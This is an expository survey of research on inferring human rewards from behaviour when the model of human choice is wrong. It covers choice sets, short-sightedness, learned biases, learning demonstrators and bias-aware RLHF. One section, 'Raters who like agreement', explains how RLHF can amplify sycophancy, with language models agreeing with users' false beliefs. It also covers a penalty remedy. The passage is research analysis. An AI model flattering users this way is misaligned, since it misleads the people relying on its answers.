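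A rough model of the bias often helped a good deal. In many cases, a machine given the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor, was better than ignoring the short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate, so that their actions reveal more. They didn't test this with people, and it would only make sense if the machine's model of them accounted for the training.

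### Options the person never considered

A model can describe perfectly how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

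The shopper saw only the expensive packet, so buying it is no evidence of a preference. Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer either packet by 1 point, and assumes β = 1. After one purchase, the robot's probability that the shopper prefers the expensive packet rises to 0.73. After ten, the odds are about 22,000 to one.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes on four grids with lava and a goal. The simulated person chose the best path from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person had a different set. They measured how much less reward the robot got than one that knew the real options. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

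| Was the best option available to the person? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's, and others | 2.06 |

The first two averages mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain, provided the person would pick the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is therefore exactly zero when both arrangements are equally likely. But real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, since people overlook options much more often than they consider options the robot has missed.

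The last row includes the largest loss, 24.7, which came from cases where the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person had only two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared this path with shorter, safer ones that the person never had, and inferred that the person wanted to take a long path through lava.

The median loss was zero in every row because the robot's beliefs often changed without changing its actions. A designer who looked only at typical cases would therefore see no problem, but the rare cases matter more here, and they can arise without an adversary.

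Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That seems sensible as protection against disasters, but it doesn't make the robot accurate. The robot assumed too many options in the peanut example and in another of their experiments, where people considered only paths that ended at the goal, although the best path avoided both the goal and the lava. The robot also considered that path, and lost 0.67 points.

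### Raters who like agreement

Developers of language models face the same problem when they fit the logistic model to people's comparisons of answers, because people may favour answers that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse what happens when the learned reward reflects this preference in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied.

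Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 62 percent of the time. With β = 1, the logistic model scores the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. The model already fits the raters' choices perfectly, so more comparisons would only make this estimate more precise. They would not correct the model's mistaken assumption that everything influencing those choices is quality.

The developers then train the language model to earn more of this reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is

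new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × learned reward)

where k is the strength of the training. If p is the original share of agreeing answers, training changes it by

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of exp(k × reward) over agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over the other answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases whenever M₁ is larger than M₀. When training is weak, this happens if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

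Suppose a model originally agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, and the learned reward scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points higher than the others. The share of agreeing answers rises to 41 percent at k = 1, 76 percent at k = 4 and 98 percent at k = 10, where k is how strongly the model pursues that reward. A modest bias in the raters can therefore make the model agree almost every time. The harm from a wrong model of the person depends on both the size of the error and how hard the machine pursues the learned reward.

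Developers can also use the reward to select the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. In this simple example, choosing from four answers raises the share of selected answers that agree to 76 percent, however small their lead in reward, because an agreeing answer is selected whenever the four include at least one.

Real answers vary more than this. Shapira and colleagues show that strong training can favour agreement even when corrections have the higher average reward, if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. Training changes little if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

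One proposed remedy for sycophancy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is the smallest that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level, so it changes the rest of the training as little as possible. To use it, developers have to know about the bias in advance and be able to recognise when an answer agrees with a false belief.

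## Can the model of the person be learned from data?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a designer who distrusts the standard human models can't learn a better one from behaviour alone, however much of it the machine observes. The machine also needs some outside knowledge of people's goals or of how people choose. With that knowledge, learned models have done well in simulation, even with demonstrators who always reached for the wrong place. Few tests have involved real people.

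### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann model all of a person's biases as part of the planner. A machine that observes only the person's behaviour has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

In the park, suppose the gate is worth 10 points and the grass −2. A walker who picks the highest value takes the pavement, because 10 is more than 8. Now reverse every sign, so that the gate is worth −10 and the grass 2, and suppose the walker always picks the lowest value. The pavement is now worth −10 and the grass −8, so this walker takes the pavement too. In general, if p is a planner and −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

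(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The two walkers behave identically on every possible map, so observing them in new places doesn't help tell them apart. But a robot that adopted the second reward function and pursued it competently would walk on the grass and avoid the gate.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the second walker. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

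Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. One combines the planner from the proof, which always outputs the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything. In another, the person is perfectly rational and gets 1 point for doing whatever they do. These programs need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any correct explanation has to contain. A sensible explanation also has to specify the size of each bias, which can vary. For instance, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the case is an argument and not a proof. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

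People often agree when they judge one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they didn't get from observation alone. A machine needs such assumptions too. Its designer could assume that people follow a known formula with one unknown number, or that they are nearly optimal. Or someone could tell the machine the true goals behind some of the behaviour.

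### Estimating β while people act

The most cautious approach keeps the Boltzmann formula and fits only β. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small quadcopter flying near a walking person. The robot's model of the person includes their destination and a preference for direct routes. The value of each step is the negative of the sum of its length and the distance that would remain.

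Suppose the goal is 4 metres ahead and the person can step 1 metre forward, back, left or right. A step forward is worth −4 and a step to the left about −5.12. The robot assigns equal probability to β = 10 and β = 0.1, so it predicts a step forward with probability 0.64. If the person steps left, the odds become about 19,000 to one in favour of β = 0.1, because a person with β = 10 would almost never step left. The robot now predicts that the next step will be forward with probability only 0.28, so it gives the person more room.

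The person may have had a good reason for the sidestep, such as coffee on the floor. Fisac and colleagues therefore interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model rather than as the person's rationality. The robot tracks about ten values of β and gives older observations less weight, because how well the model fits can change from moment to moment. The researchers demonstrated the method with a real quadcopter and a walking person, and found that it worked significantly better than a fixed β. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a similar method, in which the designer sets the lowest β according to how much unexpected movement the robot should guard against.

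These robots already had a reward function for the person. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, inferred the reward weights w and β together:

new belief in (w, β) ∝ P(behaviour | w, β) × old belief in (w, β)

The robot can infer only the product of β and the weights from behaviour, so the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights at 1. If some set of weights explains a demonstration well, the robot's belief shifts to those weights and a high β. If none does, its belief shifts to a β near 0, where all weights predict the same behaviour, so the robot learns almost nothing about them.

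The researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward function had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot found the right weights with a high β. Another demonstration, which was simulated, kept the cup away from the person's body. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, and its belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

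People can also correct a robot by pushing it as it moves. The robot then estimates β from how much effort the push wasted:

β = k / (2λ × (effort of the push − effort of the smallest push with the same effect))

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose only downward movement changes a feature the robot knows about. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways wastes 1 unit of effort, while a push of 1 down and 3 sideways wastes 9, so the second push gives an estimate of β one ninth as large. In one example, a person turned the cup upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's orientation. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly inferred that the person cared about the distance to the table, and its movements began to oscillate. With an estimated β, it mostly ignored the push.

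A robot can't tell from a low β whether it lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose. A high β can also mislead. The short-sighted person who always walks to the nearest reward behaves exactly like a careful person who dislikes the distant one, so the robot would be confident in the wrong reward function. Estimating β helps when no candidate reward explains the behaviour, but not when a wrong one explains it well.

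### Learning biases from known goals

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) argues for learning the person's planner, the process that turns goals into actions. Its example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine with the wrong model of bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

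One study represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. It tested two methods, each with a different normative assumption. In the first, the machine gets 7,000 policies with their true reward functions, fits the network to them, and then infers the rewards behind 1,000 other policies. In the second, it gets no true rewards but assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour. Both methods also assume that a person plans in the same way on similar maps.

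The demonstrators were all simulated. Some were short-sighted, some overestimated or underestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and some gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Each type had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that the machine earned by planning with the rewards it had inferred.

| Planner the machine used | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
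|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates an optimal planner | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann planner | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network fitted to behaviour with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adjusts | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| The same without the optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning, with no network | 72% | 98% | 9% |

The learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption. But for an optimal demonstrator, replacing exact planning with a learned network reduced the result from 98 to 87 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That seems too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators, because the exact planner could do very badly with them. A fairer test would also have included an exact planner that allowed for Boltzmann noise.

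The fifth row shows the impossibility result in practice. The machine predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions on new maps without the optimal start and 64 percent with it, but without it the machine learned almost nothing useful about the rewards. Better prediction also did not lead to better inference in the failed repair to Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot.

### Several ways of teaching

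*Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the robot a list of possible teaching strategies, and the robot infers both which strategy each person uses and what that person wants. In the paper's example, a robot has to sort screws into short and long, and the person points to one short screw at a time. Some people point to the longest screw they would still call short, while others pick a short screw at random.

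Suppose there are four screws, numbered from shortest to longest, and the person might count the first one, two, three or all four as short. The robot assumes that the person keeps to one strategy, either pointing to a short screw at random or always pointing to the longest short one. All four cases are equally likely at first, and so are both strategies. If the person points to screw 2, the probability that exactly two screws are short is 0.72. If they point to screw 2 again, it rises to 0.88, because someone picking at random would often have chosen another screw. If their second choice is screw 1 instead, they must be picking at random, and the probability falls to 0.59.

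In simulations with 100,000 people, this robot made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one strategy for everyone. Its performance approached that of a robot that was given each person's strategy, even when it started from a bad prior that treated the strategies as equally likely although 90 percent of people used the first.

The researchers also tested a continuous range of strategies on an 8-by-8 grid:

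P(action) ∝ exp(β × [Q-value + φ × (reward of the next square − reward of this one)])

With φ = 0, this is ordinary Boltzmann choice. A person with φ near 1 leans towards squares with higher immediate reward, and one with φ near −1 towards squares with lower immediate reward. The researchers gave the robot the formula, and it fitted φ and the reward weights. It lost less reward than robots that fixed φ at 1 or −1, the two extremes, but the researchers did not compare it with a robot that fixed φ at 0, as most IRL would. All the teachers were simulated.

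### Demonstrators who are still learning

People's behaviour changes as they learn to use a new machine or discover which films they like. Giles and Chan (2020) found in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that these changes can reveal a goal that an expert's behaviour would not.

In one example, one button usually produces an apple and the other usually a banana. Suppose the buttons are in fact random. An expert knows this and has no reason to prefer either button, so the expert's choices don't show which fruit the expert likes. A beginner, who doesn't know this, presses one button, gets an apple, and then either repeats the choice or tries the other button. If a liked fruit is worth 1 point, a disliked one −1, and β is 1, the beginner repeats the choice with probability 0.73 after a liked fruit and 0.27 after a disliked one. After seeing the beginner repeat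 the choice, the machine assigns probability 0.73 to the beginner liking apples.

To draw this inference, the machine has to know the beginner's starting beliefs and learning rule, so that only the reward is unknown. It runs the rule under each candidate reward function and checks which function best predicts the beginner's next choice. On a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate reward functions, simulated learners could reveal more about the reward than Boltzmann experts when β was 2, but the experts revealed more when β was 10.

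After 181 demonstrations, a machine that wrongly treated a learner as an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4 percent expected from guessing. The early demonstrations did the most harm, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. A machine that modeled the person as learning but assumed the wrong details of the learning rule usually still did well.

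In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) examine what a machine can be sure of without knowing exactly how a person learns. They first assume only that the person has *no regret*, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. If the person faces the same choice repeatedly, the machine can then copy their previous action. When no single choice can lose more than 1 point, the machine loses at most 1 point more in total than the person.

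But no method can guarantee that the machine will learn the rest of the reward function from such a person, who may end up always choosing the best option, like an exact optimiser. The machine can do better if the learner is a Boltzmann chooser whose estimates of the rewards become accurate. It counts the choices and calculates

value of A − value of B = (1/β) × log(times A chosen / times B chosen)

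Suppose the true difference is 1, β is 1, and the person chooses at random for the first 20 rounds and normally after that. If choices occur at their average frequencies, the formula estimates the difference as 0.78 after 100 rounds and 0.98 after 1,000, so the early random choices matter less over time. The machine still has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, and it includes an unproved conjecture about how quickly the machine could learn to match the person's choice probabilities.

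### From behaviour directly to rewards

Shah and colleagues' first method learns how rewards produce behaviour, then uses this to infer rewards from behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the first step. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with rewards for various states, so that it can predict the reward of any state from the behaviour. The network has no planner or explicit human model.

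A network's predictions provably approach the mean of the Bayesian posterior if it has enough data and can represent the right answer. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that acting on that mean is the best a robot can do on average. The proof requires the behaviour the network is used on to come from the same distribution as the behaviour it was trained on.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 training tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards for each. One kind of demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the gestures made no progress. The method also worked with a demonstrator who always reached for the mirror image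 of the goal. Such behaviour alone could never reveal the goal, but the known rewards let the network learn to reverse the mirroring.

On Shah and colleagues' maps, the method recovered nearly all of the available reward from every type of demonstrator. The loss they found in 2019 therefore came from a weakness in their planning network, and learning from known rewards can avoid that loss.

The method needs a lot of labelled data for harder tasks. In an object-moving task where the demonstrator circled a wrong position, the robot covered 78 percent of the distance, but this fell to 2 percent with only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each. The network also sometimes gave high rewards to states unlike those in its training data, and the robot then headed for them. All the demonstrators were programs whose goals the researchers had chosen, whereas people's true reward functions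 are much harder to obtain.

### Giving each comparison its own β

For language models, developers have many comparisons between answers but no true rewards. Horter and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. It estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the method sets β for that comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

The designers choose t, the level of suspicion at which β is 0.5, and k, which sets how sharply β changes around t. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little influence on the learned reward. The judge evaluates the chosen answer as well as the question, so the choice of a person who avoids a common mistake still counts fully.

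The test used about 29,000 multiple-choice problems designed to trigger biases, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. With any fixed β, the learned reward should favour the biased answer, since it wins three comparisons out of four. When the two answers have equal scores, the comparisons push the reward towards the biased answer with a strength of 3 × β(biased) and towards the correct one with a strength of β(correct). The correct answer therefore gets the higher reward only if the comparisons it wins have more than three times the β of the others.

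The results fit this arithmetic. The language model chose the correct answer 42 percent of the time before training and about 2 percent of the time after training with a fixed β. With a separate β for each comparison, it was correct 68 percent of the time, falling to 54 percent when annotators preferred the biased answer five times as often. If every annotator had chosen the biased answer, no positive β could have made the correct one win.

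The benefit depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55 percent of the time. The normative assumptions here are the judge's opinion of what counts as a mistake and the 20 annotated examples of each bias that the researchers used to correct it. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences could be paternalistic. These problems had known correct answers, which many real preferences lack.

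### From doing a task to teaching it

None of these experiments trained a model on people doing a task and then tested it on people teaching the same task. The park example shows how such a model could fail. Suppose a machine learns to infer rewards from behaviour by observing literal walkers, half of whom may walk on the grass. When it sees a single walk over the pavement, its best estimate of the weight on grass is −1.33. If it had learned from pedagogic walkers, its best estimate would be −2. More recordings of literal walkers would only bring its estimate closer to −1.33, which is wrong when the walker is teaching.

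Designers may record people before the robot exists, and people could easily start teaching once they know that it learns from them. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way on similar maps. This assumption could then fail even on an identical map, because a teacher also cares about what the robot will infer.

Estimating β during the interaction could make things worse. In Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, teachers made loops in their routes to make their demonstrations especially informative. A robot that assumed efficient routes would treat these loops as errors, lower its estimate of β, and learn less from the demonstrations.

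Milli and Dragan found some encouraging evidence. Their literal robot inferred rewards at least as well from people who were teaching as from people who weren't. But its model had a single β that researchers had set in advance, and a flexible network might learn habits that people drop when they teach. Losey and O'Malley's approach could handle this change if the designer included realistic teaching strategies in the list. It would also have to allow for people who switch between teaching and doing, and the researchers suggest giving older observations less weight to account for this.

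Ho and colleagues' recordings could test this directly, because the true rewards are known for both groups. Researchers could fit a model to the people doing the task, then measure how well it infers rewards from the people teaching. With 464 demonstrations and only eight reward functions, the data would suit a model with a few adjustable numbers much better than a large neural network.
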